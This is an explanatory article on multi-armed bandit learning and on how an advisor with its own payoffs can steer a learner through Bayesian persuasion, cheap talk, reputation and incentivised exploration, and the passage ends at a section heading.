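# How an advisor with its own payoffs can steer a learner in bandit problems

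## A bandit player, an advisor and two sets of payoffs

A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which a player chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value and learns what an option is worth only by choosing it. The name comes from slot machines, nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines that look identical but pay out at different rates. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have worked on the problem since 1933, when William Thompson posed it with clinical trials in mind, and it remains the standard simple model of learning by trial and error. Many real players get recommendations from an advisor, such as a shopping site, a broker or an app, whose payoffs from the same choices often differ from theirs. The advisor's influence over the player's choices depends a great deal on how the player learns.

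### The bandit problem

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the basic version with K arms (the options) and T rounds. In each round, the player pulls one arm and collects a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution, unknown to the player at the start, and each pull is an independent draw from it. The main property of arm a is its mean reward, μ_a. The simplest kind of arm gives a reward of 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise, so its mean is that probability. Slivkins's examples include a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and counts clicks, and a doctor who treats one patient after another and sees how well each treatment works.

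The player sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. Similarly, a doctor choosing between two drugs never finds out how the patient would have done on the other one. An investor, by contrast, can see the price of every stock, including those they didn't buy. Each pull therefore gives the player both a reward and information about that arm, but the player often learns little from the arm that earns the most. Pulling the arm that looks best so far is called exploitation, and pulling another to learn more about it is called exploration.

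The usual yardstick is regret, the amount by which the player falls short of what the best single arm would have brought. If μ_max is the highest mean and N_a(T) counts the pulls of arm a in T rounds, then

R(T) = Σ_a (μ_max − μ_a) · N_a(T)

so every pull of an inferior arm adds that arm's shortfall to the bill. The minimum one asks of a learner is that regret grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round goes to zero. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, also give a version in terms of the rewards actually drawn: what the best fixed arm would have paid in those very rounds, minus the player's takings. For a player alone the two versions agree up to a term of order √T. With an advisor present they can come apart, because the advisor may know something about a round's draw before the player pulls. A player who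 pulls an inferior arm only in the rounds when it happens to pay looks bad if one counts means and very good if one counts money.

### Five ways to learn

A greedy player pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. Foster and Rakhlin show how this can fail with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1/2 and one that gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The player first tries each arm once. With probability 1/4, the better arm gives 0 on its trial, so its average is 0 and the player never pulls it again. Regret then grows by 1/4 every round.

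The epsilon-greedy player picks an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise does what the greedy player does. Unlike the greedy player, it never gives up on an arm for good, but it also keeps pulling arms after it has strong evidence that they are poor. Even with ε tuned to the number of rounds T, the guarantee on its regret grows like T^(2/3).

An upper confidence bound (UCB) player adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff and pulls the arm with the highest sum. In Slivkins's textbook the bonus is √(2 log T / n), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of times the player has pulled that arm. An arm can have the highest sum because its average is high or because the player has rarely pulled it, and each pull shrinks its bonus. The player's regret grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor, and Foster and Rakhlin show that no algorithm can improve on √T growth in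 the worst case. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this regret is about 1,000, compared with 10,000 if regret grew like T^(2/3).

Thompson sampling, from Thompson's 1933 paper, starts with a prior belief about the arms' mean payoffs and updates it by Bayes' rule. In each round the player draws one set of means at random from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest mean in that set. The chance of pulling an arm therefore equals the probability the player currently assigns to that arm being best.

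Exponential weights does not assume that rewards come from fixed distributions; an adversary could have chosen them in advance. The player keeps a weight on each arm and picks arms with probability proportional to weight. In the bandit version, Exp3, the player turns each reward into a loss (1 minus the reward) and divides it by the probability of picking that arm. It then multiplies the arm's weight by exp(−η × the result), where η sets the speed of learning. The division compensates for how rarely the player sees rewards from arms it seldom picks. Regret again grows like √T.

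Computer scientists designed most of these algorithms to perform well rather than to describe people. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, nonetheless propose epsilon-greedy, UCB and exponential weights as reasonable models of how real decision-makers adapt. They argue this partly because the usual alternative, a player who always works out the optimal response, often fails to match observed behaviour.

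### An advisor with payoffs of its own

The player is the user, and the advisor recommends an arm to the user in each round. When the user pulls arm a, the user gets a reward with mean μ_a and the advisor gets w_a. Payoffs are misaligned when the advisor's best arm is not always the user's best arm. The target arm is the arm the advisor wants the user to pull.

An advisor whose payoffs differ from the learner's may still mean well. *Misalignment, Learning, and Ranking* (Agarwal, Niazadeh and Patil, 2024) mentions a fitness app whose users drift towards easy workouts while the platform cares about their health. The problem has the same formal structure when a retailer pushes its highest-margin product, so tools for studying well-meaning advisors also apply to self-serving ones.

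A small example has two arms. In every round, arm 1 pays the user 1 with probability 0.6 and arm 2 pays 1 with probability 0.5, independently of each other, and each pays 0 otherwise. The advisor earns 1 when the user pulls arm 2 and 0 when the user pulls arm 1. So μ = (0.6, 0.5), w = (0, 1), and arm 2 is the target arm. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) uses the same advisor payoffs for an advisor who always prefers arm 2. A user who knows the probabilities, chooses once and gets no advice takes arm 1.

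The value of the advice depends on what the advisor knows, which the example doesn't specify. If the advisor knows only the figures 0.6 and 0.5, it has nothing to tell a user who also knows them. But if it sees before each round which arms are about to pay, it has useful information, and a user who refuses to listen gives up money.

Researchers have made different assumptions about what the advisor and the users can observe. In Slivkins's model, the advisor observes every user's choice and reward, while each user sees only the message addressed to them, so the advisor's advantage comes from pooling many people's experience. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the platform knows what users like but learns its own payoff from an item only after someone picks it. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) considers a user who keeps the rewards private,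 so the system sees only which recommendations the user accepts. The system can still identify the best arm, but the number of interactions it needs is of order 1/δ, where δ is the allowed chance of error, so halving δ roughly doubles that number.

A player's choices can still reveal a lot about the rewards. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that pulls arms on a person's behalf and sees the person's requests but not the rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1, and the person requests the arm just pulled after a 1 and a different arm after a 0, the robot can infer every reward from the next request.

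### Measuring influence

Influence is the expected share of rounds that the user spends on the target arm with the advisor present, minus the share without:

influence = E[N_target(T) with advisor] / T − E[N_target(T) without advisor] / T

For a user who chooses once, T is 1 and influence is the difference between two probabilities. In the example, the baseline is zero, so influence is the probability that the user chooses arm 2. In other cases, influence can be negative if the user distrusts the advisor enough to do the opposite of what it recommends.

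The subtraction matters for a returning user because a platform's favoured option may do well with little help from the platform. Suppose the user in the example has to learn the odds unaided. A greedy user tries each arm once, and with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, arm 1 fails and arm 2 succeeds. Arm 1's average is then 0 and arm 2's can never fall back to 0, so the user stays on arm 2 for good without any recommendation. An epsilon-greedy user with ε = 0.1 chooses arm 2 in at least 5% of rounds on average. A UCB user keeps trying arm 2 because it takes a long time to tell 0.6 from 0.5. With T = 1,000, the bonus on an arm is still about 0.37 after a hundred pulls, well above the gap of 0.1.

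Influence also doesn't measure harm to the user, which is measured by regret. An advisor can in principle have a great deal of influence over a user without leaving them worse off. A pull of arm 2 made without knowing the round's draws loses the user 0.1 on average, but a pull based on good inside information may lose nothing or even bring a gain.

### Why a user would follow a recommendation

A recommendation does not change either arm. A user who ignores it pulls each arm with the same probability as before, so the advisor has no influence. Any user can do this, but loses the benefit of whatever the advisor knows. Every result about steering by advice therefore depends on an assumed reason for the user to listen.

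Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, make that reason explicit. Their advisor names the user's best action with probability p and its own favourite otherwise. The user follows the advice only if this mixture earns at least what the user could earn unaided, so p has a minimum, which rises with the quality of the user's own observations. In their simulations, where both sides learn, the advice favours the advisor when the user observes little and favours the user when the user observes a lot. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), each user instead keeps a running estimate of what every action yields after every possible recommendation, and follows a recommendation only if the recommended action has the highest estimate. A user can thus learn to trust the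 advisor on one arm and disregard it on another.

Models of the user differ on three points that affect what the advisor can achieve. One is whether the user chooses once or comes back. A one-time user has no track record to consult and cannot punish bad advice later. Bayesian persuasion and incentivised exploration both assume one-time users. In Bayesian persuasion, an informed party decides what to reveal to a single decision-maker. In incentivised exploration, an advisor gets a stream of one-time users to try arms they would rather leave to others.

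Another question is whether the user knows the advisor's rule for recommending. If so, and if the advisor has to stick to the rule (commitment), the user can work out what a recommendation implies. For example, a recommendation of arm 2 carries no information if the advisor always recommends arm 2. Slivkins's users reason this way, and they also know the prior odds. These are strong assumptions for app users, and Agarwal and colleagues object that users may know neither the mechanism nor a common prior, and that platforms may be unable to commit. Lin and Chen assume neither commitment nor this knowledge. Their user treats the recommendation as a context, a label on the round, and learns from past rounds which arm does well under which label. This requires finer measures than plain regret, namely contextual regret and swap regret.

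It also matters whether users see the results of their own pulls. Someone who takes a supplement every morning may never learn whether it works. This returning user faces the same problem each day as a one-time user, and if they also don't know the advisor's rule, they can only rely on trust. A user who sees results can detect a bad advisor, but anyone who influences the early results can also influence what the user believes.

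A wrong model of the user can lead to wrong conclusions even when no one has a conflicting interest. Chan and colleagues pair a greedy learner with a well-meaning robot that assumes the person already knows what they like, so it pulls whichever arm the person has requested most often. On some bandit problems, the pair has a positive probability of settling on the worse arm forever. This can happen because a learner's mistakes lead to more mistakes, unlike the occasional slips of someone who knows the arms.

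### Speech and stronger means

So far the advisor has only given advice. Slivkins's advisor can do nothing else, since it can't choose the arm or change the arm's payoff. Other advisors have more ways to influence the outcome, and the less they rely on advice, the less the user gains by ignoring it.

An advisor may control what the user sees. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the platform ranks the items, and each user looks at the top few and picks the one they like best. The ranking limits which items the user considers, even if the user believes nothing the platform says. In *A model of behavioral manipulation* (2023), a platform offers the user one product at a time, at a price, while the user slowly learns about quality. Some products have a gloss that makes them look better than they are for a while, and a platform that can estimate the gloss can take it into account when choosing what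 to offer.

Payments change the user's actual interests. In *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024), the user values an arm at its own worth plus any payment the advisor attaches to it, so a large enough payment makes the target arm the right choice. The advisor doesn't need to deceive the user, but it has to pay for its influence. Zhou, Liu and colleagues therefore require the system in *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (2021) to keep both its total payments and its regret low. The user can also pay the advisor, as in Sreenivas and Larson's work, where the advisor can demand a share of the user's rewards in return for its information, on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

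Lastly, the advisor may be able to alter the rewards before the user sees them, making a pull of arm 1 look like a failure when it succeeded, or the reverse. The user knows that a payment comes from the advisor, but takes an altered reward to be the arm's real one. Even a user who never reads the recommendations is exposed to this, because the greedy player's averages, the UCB player's sums and the Exp3 player's weights are all computed from the rewards the user sees.

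## Steering one choice by Bayesian persuasion

A user who chooses only once can rely only on the prior odds and what the advisor says. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies how far an advisor can move such a user when the user is fully rational and knows the advisor's goal. Its leading example is a prosecutor and a judge. Three in ten defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor wants convictions regardless. With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With an investigation that settles every case, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can raise this to 60% by designing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows the design but still convicts everyone it incriminates, because half of them are guilty.

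### The running example with an informed advisor

Slivkins restates the model for two arms. The advisor commits to a rule, possibly randomized, for choosing a message based on a private signal about the arms. It then observes the signal and sends a message. The user, who knows the rule and the prior odds, updates by Bayes' rule and pulls the arm with the higher expected reward.

In the running example, arm 1 pays with probability 0.6 and arm 2, the target arm, with probability 0.5. Suppose the advisor sees before the round whether arm 1 is good (about to pay) or bad (not about to pay), and knows no more about arm 2 than the user does. If the advisor tells the user which it is, the user pulls arm 2 when arm 1 is bad, which happens 40% of the time.

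The advisor can do better by recommending arm 2 whenever arm 1 is bad and sometimes when arm 1 is good. Let q be the probability of recommending arm 2 when arm 1 is good. The advisor then recommends arm 2 with arm 1 bad in 0.4 of all cases and with arm 1 good in 0.6q of them. The user follows the recommendation as long as arm 1 is no more likely to be good than arm 2 is to pay, so arm 1 can be good in at most half of the cases where the advisor recommends arm 2. This requires 0.6q ≤ 0.4, or q ≤ 2/3. At q = 2/3, the user pulls arm 2 with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8.

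| Chance of recommending arm 2 when arm 1 is good | Probability that the user pulls arm 2 | User's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full disclosure) | 40% | 0.8 |
| 1/3 | 60% | 0.7 |
| 2/3 (best for the advisor) | 80% | 0.6 |
| more than 2/3 | 0% | 0.6 |

The middle column also measures the advisor's influence. It grows steadily up to 80% and then drops sharply, because a user who finds recommendations of arm 2 even slightly too unreliable ignores all of them.

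When q = 2/3, the user is indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent user does what the advisor prefers. Slivkins assumes the opposite, so the advisor can bring the probability that the user pulls arm 2 as close to 80% as it likes but cannot reach it. For instance, with q = 0.66, the user strictly prefers to follow the advice and pulls arm 2 with probability 0.796.

Under the advisor's best rule, the user earns 0.6, exactly what they would earn alone by always pulling arm 1. With full disclosure they would earn 0.8, so the advisor's best rule gives them none of the 0.2 they could gain from the information.

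### What advice can do to beliefs

Advice can't push the user's beliefs in one direction on average. Before any message, the user gives arm 1 a chance of 0.6. Under its best rule, the advisor recommends arm 2 with probability 0.8, which lowers that chance to 0.5, and arm 1 with probability 0.2, which raises it to 1. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of beliefs Bayes plausible if it averages to the prior.

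Any message rule leads to a Bayes-plausible distribution when the user applies Bayes' rule correctly. The more useful fact is the converse: for every Bayes-plausible distribution there is a message rule that produces it. The recipe is Bayes' rule read backwards:

P(message | state) = P(state | message) × P(message) / P(state)

To leave the user at a belief of 0.5 with probability 0.8, the advisor recommends arm 2 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 2/3 when arm 1 is good and 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 1 when arm 1 is bad, as in the rule found above.

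The advisor can therefore ignore wording and choose among distributions of beliefs. The graph of its payoff against b, the user's belief that arm 1 is good, has height 1 for b up to 0.5 and 0 beyond that. An advisor that stays silent leaves b at the prior of 0.6 and earns 0. By sometimes moving the user to one belief and sometimes to another, the advisor can reach any point on the straight line between two points of the graph. The line from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0) has height 0.8 at b = 0.6. In general, the most that an advisor with commitment can earn is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. This height is the persuasion value U*, which is 0.8 here.

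Two features of the best rule hold well beyond the example. First, the advisor recommends arm 1, the arm it likes least, only when arm 1 is good, so a user who pulls it is certain that it is the right one. If the advisor ever recommended arm 1 when it was bad, it could recommend arm 2 in those cases instead, which would gain it pulls of arm 2 and make its recommendations of arm 2 more believable. Second, when the advisor recommends arm 2, its target, the user is only just willing to pull it. If the user were more than just willing, the advisor could recommend arm 2 a little more often and the user would still follow.

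The advisor can gain from persuasion because bad news doesn't lower its payoff. A user who learns that arm 1 is good pulls arm 1, but would have done so anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that such gains are typical when there are finitely many options. The advisor can profit from persuasion if there is some information it would like the user to know and the user isn't exactly undecided beforehand.

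### Why naming an arm is enough

An advisor gains no influence over a Bayesian user by sending reviews, charts or test reports instead of just naming an arm. Under any message rule, each message leads the user to pull some arm, so the advisor can send the name of that arm instead. A user who hears "arm 2" no longer knows which of the original messages it replaced, but arm 2 had the higher expected reward after each of those messages, so it still has the higher expected reward when averaged over them. The user therefore follows the recommendation and makes the same choices in the same circumstances as before.

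The new recommendations are incentive-compatible, meaning a user who knows the rule finds it best to follow them. Slivkins derives this from the revelation principle and notes that it relies on a Bayesian user and a committed advisor.

Extra detail can easily hurt the advisor. Its best rule gives the same recommendation when arm 1 is bad and in many of the rounds when arm 1 is good. If supporting information helped the user tell these rounds apart, the user would stop following the recommendation when arm 1 is good.

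### The general formula for two arms

Slivkins's Theorem 5 extends the calculation to other numbers. Arm 1 is worth either v_L or v_H, and the advisor knows which. Arm 2's value is independent of arm 1's, and the advisor has no private information about it. The prior means are μ1 and μ2, with v_L < μ2 ≤ μ1 ≤ v_H and μ2 < v_H, so the user leans towards arm 1 but would abandon it on learning that it was worth only v_L. The highest probability with which the advisor can get the user to pull arm 2 is

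(v_H − μ1) / (v_H − μ2)

The proof needs only Bayes plausibility. Since naming an arm is enough, consider a rule with two messages, and let p be the probability that the advisor recommends arm 2 and the user obeys. Write m2 for the expected value of arm 1 after a recommendation of arm 2, and m1 for its expected value after a recommendation of arm 1. These average to the prior mean:

p · m2 + (1 − p) · m1 = μ1

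The user obeys a recommendation of arm 2 only if m2 ≤ μ2, and m1 can't exceed v_H because arm 1 is never worth more than that. Putting both limits into the equation gives μ1 ≤ p · μ2 + (1 − p) · v_H, which rearranges to p ≤ (v_H − μ1) / (v_H − μ2). To reach the bound, the advisor needs m2 = μ2 and m1 = v_H. With p at the bound, these beliefs average to the prior, so a rule that produces them exists. (If ties go to arm 1, the advisor can only approach the bound.)

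In the running example the formula gives (1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Full disclosure gives (v_H − μ1) / (v_H − v_L), so selective disclosure multiplies the advisor's share by (v_H − v_L) / (v_H − μ2), which is 2 in the example. This factor is larger when the target arm is better. If arm 2 gave a reward with probability 0.59, the advisor could get it pulled almost 98% of the time. At 0.3 the figure is 57%, and at 0.1 it is 44%, barely above the 40% from full disclosure.

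### Why a Bayesian user cannot lose by listening

However self-serving the advisor is, the user in this model earns at least as much on average with advice as without it. After any message, the user could still pull arm 1, the arm they would have chosen alone. They pull something else only if its expected reward given the message is at least as high. Since this holds after every message, it holds on average over messages:

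E[ max over arms a of E(reward of a | message) ] ≥ max over arms a of E(reward of a)

The guarantee holds only on average. Under the advisor's best rule, the user pulls arm 2 in 40% of rounds even though arm 1 would have paid. Arm 2 also pays in half of these rounds, so the user loses a reward by following the advice in the other half, which is 20% of all rounds. Gains in another 20% of rounds, where arm 2 pays and arm 1 would not have, exactly offset these losses.

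The argument depends on the user knowing the rule and having the right prior. A user who mistakes the advisor for an honest one will follow every recommendation, so the advisor can recommend arm 2 in every round. This user earns 0.5 instead of the 0.6 they could have had. If the user believes that arm 2 pays half of the time when it really pays 30% of the time, the rule with q = 2/3 still persuades them, and they earn 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44. An advisor who knows of such a mistake has an incentive not to correct it.

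The guarantee also fails if the advisor can remove arms, change their rewards, or charge for its advice whether or not the user takes it.

### How much commitment the advisor needs

The advisor's best rule obliges it to recommend arm 1 in one out of three rounds when arm 1 is good. It earns nothing in those rounds, so something has to hold it to the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow list cases where such a commitment is realistic. American prosecutors must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. A school can adopt a coarse grading scale, and a soft-drink maker can hold a taste test in public. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the advisor doesn't have to be forced to disclose its results, as long as it can't fake them and the user knows which test it ran, because the user will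 assume the worst about any result it withholds.

The advisor can sometimes steer the user's choice even if the user doesn't know how many tests it ran. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* constructs cases in which the advisor runs several copies of the same experiment, shows only a favourable result, and shows nothing if there is none.

In the running example, the construction in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) could use two tests of arm 1. Each test always gives a bad result when arm 1 is bad, and gives one about 42% of the time when arm 1 is good. When arm 1 is good, the probability that at least one test gives a bad result is then 2/3, the same as under the best rule. The user knows that the advisor may have chosen which result to show, but is still just willing to pull arm 2.

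Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, consider an advisor that is only partly committed. It commissions a report under an announced rule, but with some probability it dictates the report's conclusion. In the running example, a dictated report always recommends arm 2. The advisor can make up for this by announcing a more honest rule, as long as the user hears "arm 2" in no more than two thirds of the rounds when arm 1 is good. An advisor that dictates half of all reports still gets its 80% by announcing a rule that recommends arm 2 in only a third of those rounds. If it dictates more than two thirds of reports, even a fully honest rule is not enough, and its influence drops from 80% to zero.

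The user earns 0.6 on either side of this drop. Lipnowski and colleagues show that in other problems, weaker commitment can leave the user better off, because the advisor has to offer more honest information to be believed.

### Cheap talk

If the advisor makes no commitment, it looks at its signal and then sends whichever message benefits it most. Economists call this cheap talk when sending a message does not itself change the advisor's payoff. With two arms and an advisor who always wants arm 2, cheap talk has no influence. If one message made the user more likely to pull arm 2 than another did, the advisor would always send the more effective one, whatever it had seen. In equilibrium, then, all the messages it actually sends must lead to arm 2 with the same probability. If that probability were above zero, arm 2 would have to be at least as good as arm 1 after every message, and so at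 least as good on average. But arm 1 is better on average, 0.6 against 0.5, so the probability is zero and the user pulls arm 1 whatever the advisor says.

This reasoning applies to a user who thinks through the advisor's motives, and it doesn't carry over directly to a user who only learns from experience what each recommendation has been worth.

The result changes when the advisor's and user's interests partly agree. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced the standard model in 1982, and Wolitzky (2024) explains a simple version in *Lecture 4*. The options lie on a line from 0 to 1. The user's best option is a point θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the line and is known only to the advisor. The advisor wants the user to choose θ + b, where b is the advisor's bias. For example, a broker might want clients to invest somewhat more than is good for them.

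The advisor can't credibly report θ, since the user would correct for the bias and the advisor would then exaggerate further. It can only report which of several intervals contains θ, and each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, at most two intervals fit, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. A user who hears "low" chooses 0.15, and one who hears "high" chooses 0.65. An advisor who sees θ = 0.3 wants the user to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. An advisor who sees any other value strictly prefers to report the correct interval. Once b reaches 0.25, only one interval is left, so the report gives the user no information about θ.

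In this model, closer interests allow more informative advice. Kamenica and Gentzkow found, however, that with commitment, better-aligned preferences can lead the advisor to reveal less.

### When the advisor has no reason to lie

Cheap talk can also work when the advisor doesn't care about the user's interests, if more than one arm serves its purpose. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.6. One of arms 2 and 3 gives 1 and the other gives 0. Each is equally likely to be the better one, and only the advisor knows which is. The advisor gets 1 if the user pulls either of them and nothing if the user pulls arm 1. Without advice, the user pulls arm 1, because the other two each have an expected reward of 0.5. If the advisor names the better arm, the user follows and both get 1. The advisor would gain nothing by naming the other arm, so the user can trust the advice. The advisor can therefore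 always steer the user away from arm 1 without committing to anything in advance.

In this example, the user's best arm is always one that the advisor is happy with. Wolitzky describes a case with more conflict, due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two products, each worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer, and wants to sell either one. The buyer can instead choose an alternative whose value only they know. If all three values are independent and uniformly distributed, the buyer purchases with probability 1/2 when the seller says nothing and 2/3 when the seller says which product is better. The seller would prefer a sale even when the buyer's alternative is better, but has no reason to lie about which product to buy. In *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008), this kind of comparison is credible because the expert's motives are open.

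The advisor is no longer fully honest when its commissions are unequal. Suppose it earns 2 from arm 3 and still 1 from arm 2. If the user followed every recommendation, the advisor would always name arm 3. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, solve a problem of the same form, in which a think tank favours one of two reforms. Applied to the three arms, their solution has the advisor name arm 3 whenever arm 3 pays, and also two times in three when arm 2 pays. A recommendation of arm 3 is then right 60% of the time. That makes arm 3 exactly as good as the safe arm, and the user pulls it half of the times it is recommended. Naming arm 3 therefore earns the advisor 1 on average, the same as naming arm 2, so it gains nothing by departing from this pattern.

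The advisor has gained nothing from the higher commission, while the user's expected reward has fallen from 1 to 0.67. With commitment, the advisor could use the same messages and the user would follow them every time, so the advisor would earn 1.83.

Lipnowski and Ravid's general result explains the gap. Without commitment, an advisor whose payoff depends only on the user's choice must get the same payoff from every message it sends, or it would send only those with the highest payoff. On the graph of its payoff against the user's beliefs, it can therefore connect only points of equal height, whereas an advisor with commitment can also connect points of different heights. In the two-arm example, the prior doesn't lie between any two beliefs at which the advisor's payoff is above zero, so the advisor gets zero from cheap talk and 0.8 with commitment. Lipnowski and Ravid also show that with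 finitely many options and states, commitment almost always helps unless cheap talk already gives the advisor its highest possible payoff.

Chung and Harbaugh tested the three-option case in the laboratory, and behaviour largely matched the theory. Recommendations were persuasive when the expert's incentives were similar for both products. When participants knew that the expert earned more from one product, they partly discounted recommendations of it and more often chose neither.

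Wolitzky has a theoretical doubt about these equilibria. They require the advisor to base its message on the facts even though it is exactly indifferent about which message to send. Even a slight private preference, such as one created by a small bonus this week for selling arm 2, would determine the message regardless of the facts. A slight dislike of lying would instead support honest advice.

### Reputation in place of commitment

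An advisor who expects to give advice again has a reason to be truthful. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), the user doesn't know the advisor's motives and can judge them only by its conduct. The advisor becomes credible by being accurate and useful over time, but at some point it may benefit from using that credibility to mislead the user.

Suppose the advisor in the running example is either honest, and always discloses whether arm 1 is good, or self-serving, and recommends arm 2 in the last round whatever it sees. The user follows that recommendation if they think there is at least a one in three chance that the advisor is honest, by the same arithmetic as for dictated reports. A self-serving advisor with that much trust always gets arm 2 pulled, compared with at most 80% of the time if the user knew its rule. Its user earns 0.5. On average over both kinds of advisor, users still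 don't lose by following the advice, but those with a self-serving advisor do.

Suppose there is also an earlier round, and a pull of arm 2 is worth 1 to the advisor in the first round and 5 in the second. The user starts with a trust of 0.4 and learns after each round what arm 1's payoff would have been. A self-serving advisor does best to be honest in the first round, even when that means losing the pull, and to recommend arm 2 in the second regardless of which arm is better for the user. A user who foresees this learns nothing about the advisor from its early honesty, but still trusts it enough to follow the second recommendation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe this as the usual pattern in such models, with the advisor building trust, exploiting it, and then losing it.

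Best and Quigley (2017) ask in *Persuasion for the Long Run* whether a long-lived advisor with known motives can earn the full persuasion value from a stream of one-time users who see its record. Usually it can't. When arm 1 is good, the 80% rule requires the advisor to recommend arm 2 in some rounds and arm 1 in others. It will do both only if it gains equally from both, so each pull it wins by misleading a user must reduce its later payoff by a full pull through lost trust. Its average payoff is then 0.4, no more than it would get by being honest. Best and Quigley's example is a seller whose products are good one time in three. Commitment would let it sell two times in three, but with a complete public record its average payoff is only 1/3. If buyers' reviews are right only 90% of the time, that payoff falls to about 0.3, because an honest seller sometimes loses trust over a mistaken bad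 review.

An earlier version of *Persuasion for the long run* describes two devices for a seller who can't commit to how it will advise buyers. In the first, the seller flips a coin under a cup before giving advice and lets the buyer look at it afterwards. The seller lies about a bad product only when the coin shows heads, and anyone can check that it kept to this rule. With accurate reviews, the coin fully replaces commitment. In the second, a rating service shows buyers only "good" or "bad" and tests the seller's record from time to time, without telling buyers when. Buyers can't tell in which rounds the seller is lying, so they go by its average behaviour, and the seller comes close to the persuasion value even when reviews are noisy. The published version shows that coarse summary records can support Bayesian persuasion without lowering the advisor's payoff.

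This doesn't necessarily benefit users. When the seller earns the persuasion value, the buyers in the example gain nothing from its information, whereas a complete and accurate record can support honest advice that benefits them. A rating service could also require near-complete honesty in its test, so the outcome for users depends on the standard it picks.

Bandit feedback makes all of this harder. A buyer finds out about a bad product by buying it, but a user who pulls arm 2 on the advisor's recommendation never sees what reward arm 1 would have given. Arm 2's reward isn't evidence about arm 1 either, because the arms are independent. Unless someone else reveals arm 1's results, users can check only how often the advisor recommends each arm. An honest advisor recommends arm 2 in about 40% of rounds, so one that recommends it in 95% stands out. A quota on recommendations can even make the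 advisor truthful. If the advisor may recommend arm 2 only a fixed number of times, its payoff is the same whichever rounds it picks, so it has no reason to avoid picking those in which arm 1 is bad. *Dynamic cheap talk without feedback* mentions statistical tests, reputation and coarse summaries of past play among the substitutes for commitment that economists have studied.

In 2002, the American brokerage industry's regulator imposed a rule of this kind, requiring brokers to publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. According to the studies that Best and Quigley cite, "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42% of the total, and stock prices began to respond more strongly to those that remained.

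## Many users who each choose once: incentivised exploration

In Bayesian persuasion, the advisor has private information from the start, but in a bandit problem the advisor learns what an arm is worth only after some user has pulled it. A user who chooses once has no reason to try an arm that looks worse, because they would expect a lower reward and only later users would benefit from what was learned. Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry posed this problem in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2014) and solved it for two arms whose rewards never vary. Yeon-Koo Che and Johannes Hörner (2018) independently studied a version in which information arrives continuously. Economists and computer scientists now call the problem incentivised exploration.

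In most of this work, the advisor is well-meaning and wants users as a group to find the best arm. It can persuade each user only by using what it has learned from earlier users.

### How a good arm goes untried

In the two-arm model that Slivkins presents, the true mean rewards μ1 and μ2 are drawn once from a prior distribution, before the first user arrives. Everyone knows the prior but not the means drawn from it. The prior expectations of the means are μ1⁰ and μ2⁰, with μ1⁰ ≥ μ2⁰. In each of T rounds, a new user arrives who knows the round number and the advisor's rule. The user receives a message from the advisor, pulls the arm with the higher expected reward, and leaves.

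Suppose the advisor publishes every result. Arm 1 gives a reward of either 0.4 every time or 0.8 every time, with equal odds. Independently, arm 2 gives either 0 every time or 1 every time, also with equal odds. The first user pulls arm 1 because its expected reward is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for arm 2. If the reward is 0.8, no later user has a reason to try arm 2, even though there is a 1/2 chance that it gives 1. So with probability 1/4, every user gets 0.8 when they could have got 1.

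The problem remains when rewards are noisy. Slivkins proves that users who see the full history never try arm 2 with probability at least μ1⁰ − μ2⁰, however many of them there are. The proof tracks arm 1's expected lead over arm 2 given all results so far. This lead starts at μ1⁰ − μ2⁰. Since beliefs must average to the prior, its average stays there, even if one stops the clock at the first pull of arm 2. Users pull arm 2 only once the lead has fallen to zero or below, and the lead can never exceed 1, so

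μ1⁰ − μ2⁰ ≤ Pr(someone tries arm 2) × 0 + Pr(nobody tries arm 2) × 1

In the example, the bound is 0.1 and the true probability is 0.5, so the bound can be far below the true value. It is still enough to show that, if the arms are independent and each mean could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, users' expected regret under full disclosure grows in proportion to T, while a good bandit algorithm keeps it to about √T.

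Saying nothing doesn't help either, because every user then pulls arm 1. To get users to try arm 2 reliably, the advisor has to use some of what it knows and hold back the rest.

### Hidden persuasion

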